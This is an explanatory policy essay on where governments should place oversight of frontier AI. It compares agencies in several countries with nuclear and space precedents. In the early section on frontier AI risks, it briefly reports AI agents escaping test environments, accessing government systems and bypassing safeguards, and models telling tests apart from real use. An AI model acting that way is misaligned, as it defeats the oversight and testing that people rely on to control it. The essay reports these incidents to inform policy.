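# Should frontier AI oversight sit with a technology-specific agency near the head of government?

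## What the question asks and where frontier AI oversight sits in late 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, together with the systems that companies build on them. Since 2023 governments have been setting up offices to monitor this technology. They have put these offices in commerce or science ministries, on the staff of a president or prime minister, and in existing internet regulators. Some people want one body devoted to the technology, with direct access to the head of government. Others would leave the work to the existing regulators of medicine, finance and transport, who know the settings where people use AI.

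### What sets frontier AI apart

The question is difficult mostly because frontier models are general-purpose. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, uses the term for models that can do a wide variety of tasks instead of one specialised job. Software that looks for tumours in X-ray images, by contrast, does one job. A medical regulator can check whether it finds tumours, and when it fails, the harm falls on patients of the hospital that bought it. A frontier model that helps the radiologist write up the scan can also write software, explain a laboratory procedure and operate a computer by itself, so no regulator responsible for a single use sees everything the model can do.

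Biological weapons and hacking are among the dangers that dominate the discussion. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent (a system that acts with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal and state-linked attackers already use such tools. The same skill helps defenders, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side gains more.

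The remaining danger is that agents act outside their instructions. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control, which they define as a situation where nobody has a clear path to regaining it. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed agents that had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. These incidents do not meet Bengio and colleagues' definition, but they show harm starting inside a developer's own test environment, before there is any product for a sectoral regulator to inspect.

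Testing is also getting harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are all a user needs to run it), no one can recall them.

Officials need a working rule for which models count as frontier AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) defines them as highly capable models whose capabilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. This definition describes the models well but is a poor trigger for oversight, because nobody knows what a model can do until the developer has trained it. Governments have therefore used the amount of computation as a proxy. Belfield (2024) wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that 10²⁶ operations in training had become the standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Training on that scale takes months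 and a great deal of hardware, so a government can learn of it beforehand. But the proxy has become less reliable, as Bengio and colleagues found that gains increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from extra computing power when the model is used.

The United States now uses a third method. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies run a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, decides which models are "covered frontier models". Because the test concerns hacking, a model that is dangerous only in biology could fall outside the definition, so whoever sets the definition also decides part of what oversight will examine.

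### Four functions

Oversight consists of four jobs, and a government doesn't have to give them all to one body. Each has an everyday example in road traffic.

Measuring a model is like crash-testing a car. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how US government researchers run cars with dummies inside into walls, analyse the damage and share the results with the public. AI testers try to get a model to break into a computer or explain how to handle a pathogen, and they record how far it gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this kind of testing, as does the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until this autumn was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

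In car safety, setting rules means turning the crash data into a national standard that every carmaker must meet. An AI rule might limit how much help a model can give with a pathogen, or specify what evidence a developer must produce before release. The Commons committee found ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The first it lists is that nobody has defined which harms and risks are acceptable.

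Permitting or stopping is the equivalent of driver licensing, in which the state grants a licence after a test and can take it away. Order 14409 expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, but American officials have still limited releases by asking companies to hold back. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview of its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their hacking ability. The companies complied, though it is debatable whether this amounts to a permit system.

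Responding to incidents, which means limiting the harm and then finding the cause, is the least developed of the four jobs. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. It warned that such an incident could spread faster and wider than the emergencies governments prepare for. Ministers also want a way to identify and report near misses.

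Testing models requires engineers and access to unreleased models. Making rules requires legal authority and some public argument about what risk is tolerable. Stopping a release requires the power to act within days. AISI has the engineers but little of the rest. The Commons committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or action when the government's assessment differs from the company's.

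### Four design choices

Anyone who calls for "an AI agency near the president" is making four choices at once.

Oversight bodies differ in scope, distance from the head of government and mandate. A technology-specific agency oversees frontier models wherever people use them, while a sectoral regulator oversees a field such as aviation or banking, whatever technology is used there. A useful measure of an agency's distance from the head of government is its reporting line: who appoints and can dismiss the agency's head, directs its work and controls its money. An agency may only regulate, or it may also have the task of helping the industry grow, which is called a double mandate.

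The last choice, independence, needs a qualifier whenever the word is used, because it can mean protection from elected leaders or protection from the industry. AISI is part of the government and has no commercial stake in any model, but it depends on the industry for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. The Commons committee holds that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. On that view, the case for insulation from politics is strong for measurement and weaker for setting the thresholds.

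An agency's specialisation, its mandate and its closeness to the head of government can vary separately. CAISSI and AISI are both specialised, but both sit inside ordinary departments some way below the head of government. China's central commission for cyberspace is chaired by the country's leader but covers all internet policy. An office close to a prime minister could work purely on safety or purely on growth. Independence from the executive does tend to increase with distance, because a leader can more easily pressure a nearby agency. A statute can weaken that link, for instance by giving an agency's head a fixed term while requiring regular briefings to the leader.

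An agency can also be closer to the head of government than its formal position suggests. AISI's website places it within the science department, but in September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), that Leung would also be security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce. At the end of November, AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister directly in a public *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by de Zoete and Burnikell (2026).

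### Where oversight sits now

In the United States, CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and tests models, though officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two anonymous former officials. President Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal policy. It reports to him and his chief of staff, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Order 14409 gives other duties to the NSA, the Treasury and the civilian cyber-defence agency. It also sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.

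The United Kingdom has AISI for testing but, as the Commons committee says, no legislative framework for frontier AI. Policy has moved towards the centre of government. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office announced the prime minister's AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, in *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, and national authorities supervise most other AI according to its use. The Office is specialised but sits several layers below the Commission's president.

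Asian governments, going by the laws and guidelines in force in January 2026, range more widely. Later reshuffles may have changed the details.

China regulates public generative AI services through the Cyberspace Administration, which also handles online content and data. Rules from 2023 require providers whose services could sway public opinion to pass a security assessment and register. The administration also staffs the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs.

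Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters, with the prime minister as chair and the other ministers as members. The Act contains no penalties, and its main purpose is to encourage AI research and use. Testing is the job of an AI safety institute much lower in the hierarchy, inside a government-backed technology agency.

South Korea has a similar arrangement. The president chairs a national council on AI strategy, and the science ministry administers the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act supports the industry and sets safety duties for the largest models. A separate safety institute operates within a public research institute.

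In India, the electronics and information technology ministry still leads on AI. It runs both the national programme to build up AI and a network of researchers that serves as a safety institute. The government's November 2025 guidelines advised against a new AI law for now and relied on existing regulators, with a group to coordinate them.

None of these seven has a body that is devoted to frontier AI, works beside the head of government and holds all four functions, as advocates of concentration propose. China comes closest on rules and permission, but the body it uses covers the whole internet. In Japan and South Korea, the leader chairs the strategy body while testers work several levels down, so the functions closest to the leader have so far been coordination and promotion.

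### Why people reach for nuclear and space bodies

Few AI bodies are old enough to judge, so people on every side look to earlier technologies, above all atomic energy. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. The works' usual reasons for the comparison are that both technologies can do great good and great harm, that the worst harms could be society-wide, and that rival states want to lead in both. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent before the US Senate.

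Space offers two comparisons with AI. One is the Cold War race between the superpowers, in which prestige mattered a good deal. The other is the approval of individual rocket launches, which Belfield proposes as a model for approving large training runs. Both fields also gave governments practice in building an agency around a single technology. The part of Hatz's review on domestic safety uses the US nuclear and aviation regulators as models, and several of the works it covers call for a single external oversight body with a clear mandate.

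Private ownership is the most obvious of the large differences between nuclear technology and AI. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, notes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that risky nuclear technology was largely in states' hands in the mid-1950s, while industry drives AI. Poneman, a former US deputy energy secretary, likewise writes in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* that the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment in AI are private. He still wants policy directed from the Oval Office, and a comprehensive statute modeled on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Private ownership changes the overseer's starting position more than it changes the reporting line. A government that owned the reactors already had access to them, whereas an AI overseer has to get access from a company, by law or by persuasion.

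Software is also harder to safeguard than uranium, because a thief can copy a file of weights and leave the original on the developer's computer. Uranium is heavy and radioactive, and a theft leaves a shortfall that can be detected. Belfield answers that training, at least, is physical. It needs enormous, visible data centres, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three firms, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods on the international nuclear control list. He argues that governments could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies. This is a good reply for the period before a model exists but a weak one afterwards, when the weights can be copied. It also assumes, as Belfield openly states, that progress will keep depending on ever larger amounts of computing power.

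The choice between one agency and many depends most on how many uses a technology has. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of device, and a nuclear regulator can know nearly every site it oversees. AI has applications across the whole economy, so an agency that tried to oversee every use of a frontier model would have to supervise hospitals, banks and schools. That is a strong reason to keep sectoral regulators, but a much weaker reason to oppose a specialist body for the models themselves. Röhrlich cautions against overstating the contrast, since most nuclear proliferation crises centred on disputes about where peaceful use ended.

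AI also differs from nuclear technology in that it changes faster than institutions usually respond, and no event like Hiroshima has created agreement about its danger. Röhrlich thinks the second difference is overstated. She finds the story that the shock of 1945 convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons too simple, and it took more than a decade after the war to build the first international nuclear authority.

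Hatz concludes that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, warns of failures and widens the range of policies that people will consider, none of which requires the technologies to be alike. This conclusion deserves some discount, because the review included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations for AI, so the writers it covered had mostly decided beforehand that the comparison was worth making. But the argument holds up well for questions of institutional design. The nuclear record is a poor guide to whether inspectors can find a hidden stock of chips, which depends on physics and hardware. The technology matters much less to how officials behave when one body must both promote and police an industry, or when a president can dismiss the person who brings bad news.

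## What reporting to the head of government changes

An agency's reporting line covers who appoints and dismisses its leader, sets its budget, hears its bad news and can overrule it. People who want an AI agency close to the head of government mostly want the head of government to hear its bad news, but the other powers come with that unless a law gives them to someone else.

### The five powers

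The clearest advantage of reporting to the head of government is in recruitment. Engineers who can test frontier models could earn several times a government salary at an AI company, and an invitation from a prime minister may persuade some of them when a ministry's job advertisement would not. But a leader can also choose staff for loyalty, which would give a successor from another party a reason to rebuild the agency.

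Reporting to the head of government can also help an agency get funding, because finance ministries refuse many requests and the head of government is often the only person who can overrule them. But an agency that relies on this support never has to build support in the legislature, so it has no other backers when the head of government's support ends.

The best argument for reporting to the head of government is that the agency can get its findings heard. If a tester in a department finds that an unreleased model can guide a novice through growing a pathogen, the finding passes through a director, a senior official and a minister, any of whom may have a reason to soften it, and the health and defence ministries learn of it late. One meeting with the head of government can bring in all the ministries concerned. However, leaders have little time, and an agency that formally reports to one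 may get only a few minutes a year. An official whose influence depends on those minutes may also start to hold back some unwelcome news.

An agency that reports to the head of government no longer has to worry about opposition from the trade ministry. Only the leader can block it, and the agency has nobody else in government to appeal to. This suits a safety agency as long as the leader is cautious. If the leader has staked the economy on AI, the arrangement leaves out ministers who might have argued for a delay.

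The power to dismiss regulators protects the public from those who are incompetent or reckless. But staff who have seen a colleague dismissed after an inconvenient finding may word their own findings more cautiously.

### India's atomic and space departments

India has kept nuclear energy under its prime minister since 1954 and space since 1972, so it offers decades of evidence on the arrangement's effects. In April 1948 Homi Bhabha, the physicist who founded the nuclear programme, sent Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru a note proposing a very small body with executive power that would answer directly to the prime minister. The government created an Atomic Energy Commission that year and a Department of Atomic Energy in August 1954, with Bhabha as its secretary. The prime minister has held the portfolio from the outset, as the news site The Quint points out.

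A government resolution of March 1958 gave the Commission the full administrative and financial powers of the government, within the budget that Parliament approved. Most Indian departments had to ask the finance ministry before spending money. The chairman was also the department's secretary, and he took the Commission's policy recommendations directly to the prime minister. He could overrule every other member, except that the member for finance could refer a disputed financial question to the prime minister and the finance minister.

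India's space research began inside the Department of Atomic Energy. In 1972 the government moved it to a new Department of Space, which had its own commission modeled on the atomic one and also reported to the prime minister.

The arrangement brought money and continuity, and it kept other ministries out. In 2002–03 the atomic department's budget was 33.5 billion rupees, against 4.7 billion for the ministry in charge of wind, solar, small hydropower and biomass. Bhabha ran the programme until his death in 1966, and Homi Sethna chaired the Commission from 1972 to 1983, through several changes of government. Takshashila Institution's *Shanti Act Advances Reform Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (2026) describes a nuclear establishment that kept a monopoly on operating power plants for eight decades.

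The two programmes had very different results. In 1969 the atomic department forecast 43,500 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but India had only 2,720 megawatts in 2000. *SHANTI Act and India's Nuclear Energy Governance Framework* (Oak and Budhwar, 2026) puts capacity at 8,780 megawatts, and nuclear plants supplied about 3% of India's electricity in 2024–25. The space department had a smaller budget for much of its history, but it built its own launchers and in August 2023 made India the first country to land a spacecraft near the Moon's south pole.

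India's nuclear programme fell short partly because foreign suppliers cut it off after the country's 1974 nuclear test, but the space programme also faced sanctions. Both programmes had the same reporting line, so it cannot explain the difference in their results. Reporting to the head of government seems to have made the government more patient with both. That patience can help a good programme, but it can also let a weak one avoid hard questions.

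Answering to the prime minister did not mean close supervision either. Parliament of India's *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill, 2025* (2025), the record of the December 2025 nuclear debate, shows that Jitendra Singh moved the bill. He was minister of state for atomic energy, space, science and technology, earth sciences, personnel and the Prime Minister's Office. A prime minister responsible for the whole government and a junior minister with six portfolios can't examine a reactor programme in much detail. Reporting directly to the prime minister mostly protected the programme from other ministries.

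### The safety board that answered to the commission

The same shield protected the department from its own safety regulator. The government, not Parliament, created the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983 by delegating some of its powers under the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, and it could take those powers back.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) audits the government for Parliament. CAG's *Activities of Atomic Energy Regulatory Board* (2012) compared the board with the International Atomic Energy Agency's criteria for an independent regulator and found that it had no effective independence. The board's chairman reported to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, who was also secretary of the department whose facilities the board inspected. The department decided the board's budget and had written all five sets of safety rules then in force. The maximum fine for breaking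 those rules was 500 rupees, about nine US dollars at the time, and the board had no power to impose it.

The auditors also traced how long the government had known. In 1981, a committee recommended a board founded in law. In 2000, the Cabinet told the department to prepare a comprehensive amendment. A proposal reached the Cabinet Secretariat in August 2007, but the government withdrew it a month later. Work resumed in 2010 after discarded radiation equipment from Delhi University killed one person in the city's Mayapuri district. A bill followed in 2011 but lapsed when Parliament's term ended in 2014. Throughout, the department drafting the law was the one that stood to lose control of the regulator, and no other ministry had the standing to hurry it.

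The board rejected the criticism. According to Deccan Herald, it told Parliament's accounts committee that it was "fully autonomous" in its regulatory decisions and that its legal status had not hindered them. Parthasarathy (2012), a former secretary of the board, complained that the auditors lacked technical expertise. That may be true, but the audit's main finding concerned who reported to whom, and establishing that doesn't require technical expertise.

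It is harder to show whether the structure changed any safety decision. Adinarayana Gopalakrishnan, who chaired the board from 1993 to 1996, had his staff compile a list of about 130 safety problems, and he publicly criticized the department after he left. He served one three-year term, as did the chairmen before and after him, so his departure alone does not prove retaliation. A clearer case came in 2000, when the department removed its main laboratory, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, from the board's oversight and gave that role to a committee inside the laboratory.

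In December 2025 Parliament replaced the 1962 law with the *Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act, 2025* (The Gazette of India, 2025). The Act meets some of the auditors' complaints. It puts the board in statute and lets it write safety regulations and order a business to stop. The most important line for the reporting question says that wherever the Act gives a power to the "Central Government", it means the Department of Atomic Energy. The table compares the position CAG described with the one under the Act.

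| Power | Board in 2012 | Board under the 2025 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Three years "or until further orders" | The department appoints, from names proposed by a committee that the Atomic Energy Commission sets up |
| Budget and staff | The department allocates the budget and provides administrative support | The department provides the staff and decides the chairperson's financial powers |
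| Hearing | The chairman reports to the Commission's chairman, who also heads the department | The board advises the department and recommends action to it |
| Overruling | The department writes all the rules | The board writes safety regulations, but the department can exempt facilities, and a council under the Commission's chairperson reviews the board's orders |
| Dismissal | No security for a full term | Only for listed causes such as insolvency or abuse of position, though the department decides on renewal after three years |

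The gain in job security is real, but the department still has influence through the rest of the structure. A company that objects to an order from the board can ask for a review by a four-member council. The Commission's chairperson leads the council, and its members include the head of the department's main laboratory and the board's own chairperson. Appeals then go to the electricity tribunal and the Supreme Court, so companies can take a dispute outside the nuclear establishment. The department may also exempt activities from the board's authority for reasons of national defence, and it may create separate regulators for advanced reactor designs.

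Another clause lets the department exempt a plant from any part of the Act if it considers the risk insignificant. Down To Earth's *Atomic juncture* says the board has a say in such exemptions, but the Act's text requires the Commission's approval. The magazine quotes the physicist M. V. Ramana, who sees a conflict of interest unless the board becomes much more independent. The conflict matters more now that private companies may own reactors, because the department will license firms that compete with its own.

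The Act takes effect on dates the government chooses. In August 2026 the department published draft rules for comment, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules*. The board has independence in statute and must now demonstrate it in practice, as Deccan Herald's *Can AERB power India's nuclear ambition* says. Much will depend on whether the department gives it staff who don't expect to return to the department.

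### Britain's taskforce and its move into a department

For a few months, the chair of the United Kingdom's AI taskforce reported directly to the prime minister, but the government then ended the arrangement. Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce on AI models in April 2023 with £100 million, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. He reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, although the science and technology department housed the staff. In September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

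For those months, closeness to the prime minister worked much as its advocates hope. The taskforce had money before it had a plan for spending it. Its advisory board was joined by the director of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, whom few new offices in a science ministry could have recruited. Sunak announced in June that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had promised early or priority access to their models for safety research, the kind of promise companies make more readily to a prime minister than to a civil servant.

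In November 2023 the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, as a lasting part of the department. Hogarth stayed as chair. The promises of access were loose, and Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the companies had not yet let the institute test models before release. Testing before release became more regular later that year, after the institute had built a reputation for competence. This suggests that a leader can help an agency get access at first, but that keeping it depends on the agency's technical staff.

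The institute also outlasted Sunak, its patron. Labour kept it after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024 and renamed it in February 2025. An incoming prime minister could have closed Sunak's personal taskforce without much argument, but closing part of a department, with staff on contracts and tests under way, takes more effort. One case can't prove that moving into a department saved the institute, since Labour had supported AI testing anyway. A body in a department can regain access to the prime minister through one person, without changing where it reports, as Jade Leung's appointment as security adviser to the current prime minister's taskforce shows.

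### The American testing centre and the White House

CAISI staff, by contrast, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The officials stayed anonymous to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that, to please the industry, the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. Supporters hope that closeness to the president will bring prominence and perhaps money. Both would help the centre, which has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, and has stopped publishing its reports.

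The arrangement is troubling because it is informal. If a published order moved the centre to the White House, Congress would know whom to question and could attach conditions to the money. Under an informal arrangement, the Commerce Department remains answerable on paper while somebody else gives instructions, and an outsider who suspects that a finding has changed has no document to ask for. A president can give an agency the attention and money supporters hope for through a formal reporting line instead.

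The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, as director, then replaced him within days with Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Associated Press describes this as a hiring and a firing. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still in the onboarding process when the department chose Fall. The department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as the centre's acting director since then.

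Mitchell notes that Anthropic was then in open conflict with the administration. It had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". No source shows that this conflict decided Burns's case. But the episode took place while the centre was still formally part of a department, so distance from the White House had not protected the post. Without a statute on how the director gets and keeps the job, the difference between the Commerce Department and the White House is smaller than it looks on the organisation chart.

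The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has the formal reporting line to the president that the testing centre lacks. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, leads it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. ABC News also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office.

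A group with those members can settle disputes between departments quickly. In his announcement, Trump gave it the task of keeping the United States in the lead and protecting Americans' interests, so the same group is responsible for both promotion and protection. Every member also has another full-time job. An intelligence director can see classified evidence about dangerous models that a civilian tester may not, but that access is no substitute for an inspectorate.

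### What American law still allows

Until this year, the US Congress could ease regulators' fear of dismissal by creating a commission whose members the president could remove only for cause, such as neglect of duty or misconduct. The Supreme Court approved that design for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935, and Congress used it repeatedly afterwards.

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the same commission, without giving a cause of that kind, and she sued. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ended removal protection for the heads of most federal agencies. The same day it exempted the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in *Trump v. Cook*, which arose from Trump's attempt to remove one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations about her mortgage applications.

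Congress probably can't give an AI agency the Federal Reserve's exception to the president's power to fire agency heads at will. In an interim order of May 2025, the Supreme Court described the Fed as a uniquely structured, quasi-private body in the tradition of the early national banks, and an AI agency would not belong to that tradition. A proposal for an American AI regulator "modelled on the Fed" therefore now has a central constitutional problem.

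An agency can still have some limited independence from the president. Congress can require Senate confirmation and set qualifications for the head. It can order the agency to publish its test results, and that duty remains if the president dismisses the head. Courts can strike down a decision if the agency gives no reasoned basis for it. Career staff have civil-service protection, though the administration has moved to remove it from some policy posts. Congress can also pay a laboratory outside the government to do the testing. The president can't dismiss its director, although officials can end the contract. *Slaughter* doesn't affect independence from the industry, so Congress can still ban officials from owning AI shares or moving straight to an AI company.

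An agency can face heavy pressure from the president even with a strong statute, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has. The law allows the president to remove its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to send their major draft rules to the White House for review. In May he ordered the commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. In June he dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause. The White House said organisations work better when their leaders pursue the same goals. In September Bradley Crowell, who remained on the commission, told senators that he could be fired any day for reasons unknown to him.

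E&E News reported in July 2025 that a representative of the president's cost-cutting team had told the commission's leaders to expect to "rubber stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested. If that account is right, the pressure was about the content of safety decisions as well as their speed.

Faster reviews had support from both parties, though. Congress had told the commission to work faster in a 2024 law that passed the Senate 88 to 2, and many engineers thought its reviews were needlessly slow. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the originally scheduled 27. It is too early to say how this has affected safety, because most reactors on the new timetable will not run for years.

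### What political scientists have measured

The best data on insulation come from the United States before these changes. David Lewis, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, listed more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), he found that 62% of them had disappeared by the end of the period, and that the risk of termination rose when hostile politicians took power. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), he found that agencies lasted longer when they had more protection from the president, such as a location outside the departments, a board at the head and fixed terms.

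The longer life of agencies insulated from presidents is a reason to worry about placing an AI overseer in any leader's personal office. But survival is a poor measure of good work, and an agency can last for decades because nobody bothers to close it. Congress also tends to insulate the agencies it cares about from presidents it distrusts, so some of their longer life may come from the support they started with.

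Lewis also studied whether political appointees or career officials run programmes better. President George W. Bush's budget office had graded federal programmes out of 100 for their purpose, planning, management and results. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007) compared about 600 of these grades and found that programmes in bureaus run by appointees scored roughly five points lower than those in bureaus run by career officials, after allowing for differences between programmes and agencies. The career managers' longer tenure and greater experience of the bureau were related to performance, but the appointees' additional education and more varied experience were not.

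The five-point gap is modest, and presidents may send appointees to bureaus that are already in trouble. But the grades came from the president's own budget office, which had no obvious reason to mark his appointees down. The finding is directly relevant to CAISI, where neither of this year's two choices for director has stayed long enough to gain the experience that Lewis found useful.

In *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015), Jennifer Selin applied a statistical model to 50 structural features of 321 federal agencies and found two dimensions of independence. The first is limits on whom the president can appoint and remove. The second is limits on political review of the agency's decisions, for example whether it must clear its budget request or draft rules with the White House. An agency can score high on one and low on the other, so the usual split between "independent" and "executive"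 agencies hides a lot of variation.

In terms of Selin's measure, *Slaughter* removed one important protection from the first dimension, and the February 2025 order weakened the second for nearly every agency at once. Congress could restore some of the second by statute, for instance by letting a testing body send its findings to Congress without clearance. But Selin's scores describe law on paper, so an informal request to report to a White House office would not change any agency's score.

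### Partisan use and accountability

The most serious worry about putting the overseer close to the head of government is that a leader could use it to hurt opponents or help friends. Testing gives a government access to a company's unreleased model and its security weaknesses, and a bad result can delay a product worth billions. A leader with a grievance could order a slow test for one company and a quick one for another, and both would look like caution. This worry already arises in the United States, where the administration that called Anthropic a security risk has also asked it to restrict the release of models. The models' hacking ability may have entirely justified the request, but outsiders can't check that if the people who measure the danger answer to officials with a grudge against the company.

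Elena Kagan, then a law professor and now a Supreme Court justice, made a good case for presidential control in *Presidential Administration* (2001). She argued that a president's direction makes it clearer to the public who is responsible for a decision, and gets more done than agencies left to themselves. Voters can't remove an insulated board, whether it approves a dangerous model or blocks a useful one. India's safety board is also a warning, because the nuclear establishment was remote from ordinary ministries and from close questioning in Parliament, and for thirty years nobody else could push the reform through.

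Kagan's argument strongly supports letting the head of government decide which risks to accept, but only weakly supports giving them control over how models are measured, since voters gain nothing when a politician can change a test result. Accountability also depends on the public knowing that the leader intervened. Kagan had in mind presidents who issued directives openly and took credit for them, which is very different from making an unannounced request to a small testing office.

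Britain allows open intervention in monetary policy, for example. The Bank of England sets interest rates without political approval, but the Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give it directions by order in extreme economic circumstances. The Treasury has to put the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. No government has ever used the power.

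## The Atomic Energy Commission and the double mandate to promote and regulate

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was formally better protected from the head of government than India's nuclear establishment. Presidents appointed its five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirmed them, and they decided by majority vote. Congress still broke the agency up in 1974, after twenty years in which it had both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed it. The AEC is the standard warning against such a double mandate, though promotion badly damaged some of its safety work and hardly affected other parts.

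### From monopoly to industry

Congress created the AEC in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, mainly to make weapons. The Act gave the agency ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel bombs) and of the plants that made bomb components, and it barred companies from using atomic energy commercially. The AEC did most of its work through contractors. In 1952 it had about 6,700 employees, while 135,000 people worked for contractors such as General Electric and Union Carbide (Walker 1992, *Containing the Atom*).

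By 1954, the Cold War rivalry that had justified the government's monopoly was the main reason to end it. The country had no urgent need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop it first. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress opened the technology to companies, made a commercial industry a national goal and instructed the AEC to protect the public from radiation. The agency now had to build weapons, promote reactors and keep them safe. These jobs "proved to be incompatible" in a single agency, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). Both men were historians at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) when they wrote it, and they may be inclined to think well of the NRC, which was created when the AEC was split up. Walker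 says that the NRC gave him every relevant document and left the conclusions to him.

Companies were slow to take up the offer because reactors cost far more than coal plants and an accident could ruin the owner. In 1955 the AEC offered to do research for them in its own laboratories, subsidize their research and let them use government fuel free for seven years. Meanwhile, its new regulatory staff was writing the rules those companies would have to meet. That year Commissioner Willard Libby said the great hazard was that "unnecessary regulation" might kill the benefits of the atom at birth.

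### How a licence passed through the agency

A company that wanted to build a reactor sent the AEC a safety analysis covering the site, the design and the plan of operation. The regulatory staff and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, each reviewed it and made recommendations to the commissioners, who voted on a construction permit. Once the plant was complete, the AEC checked it against the safety requirements and issued a licence to load fuel and operate.

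The company didn't need a final design to get the construction permit. It only had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site "without undue risk". This made sense because the technology was changing too fast for universal standards and the AEC wanted companies to try several designs. But the approach put off the hardest questions until after the company had spent its money, when refusing a licence would be most painful.

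In January 1956 a group of utilities under Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces more fuel than it consumes, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The advisory committee reported privately that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he had been invited to the August groundbreaking and planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Murray disclosed the advisers' conclusions. The AEC refused to give their report to Michigan's governor and offered it to its oversight committee in Congress only if the committee kept it confidential.

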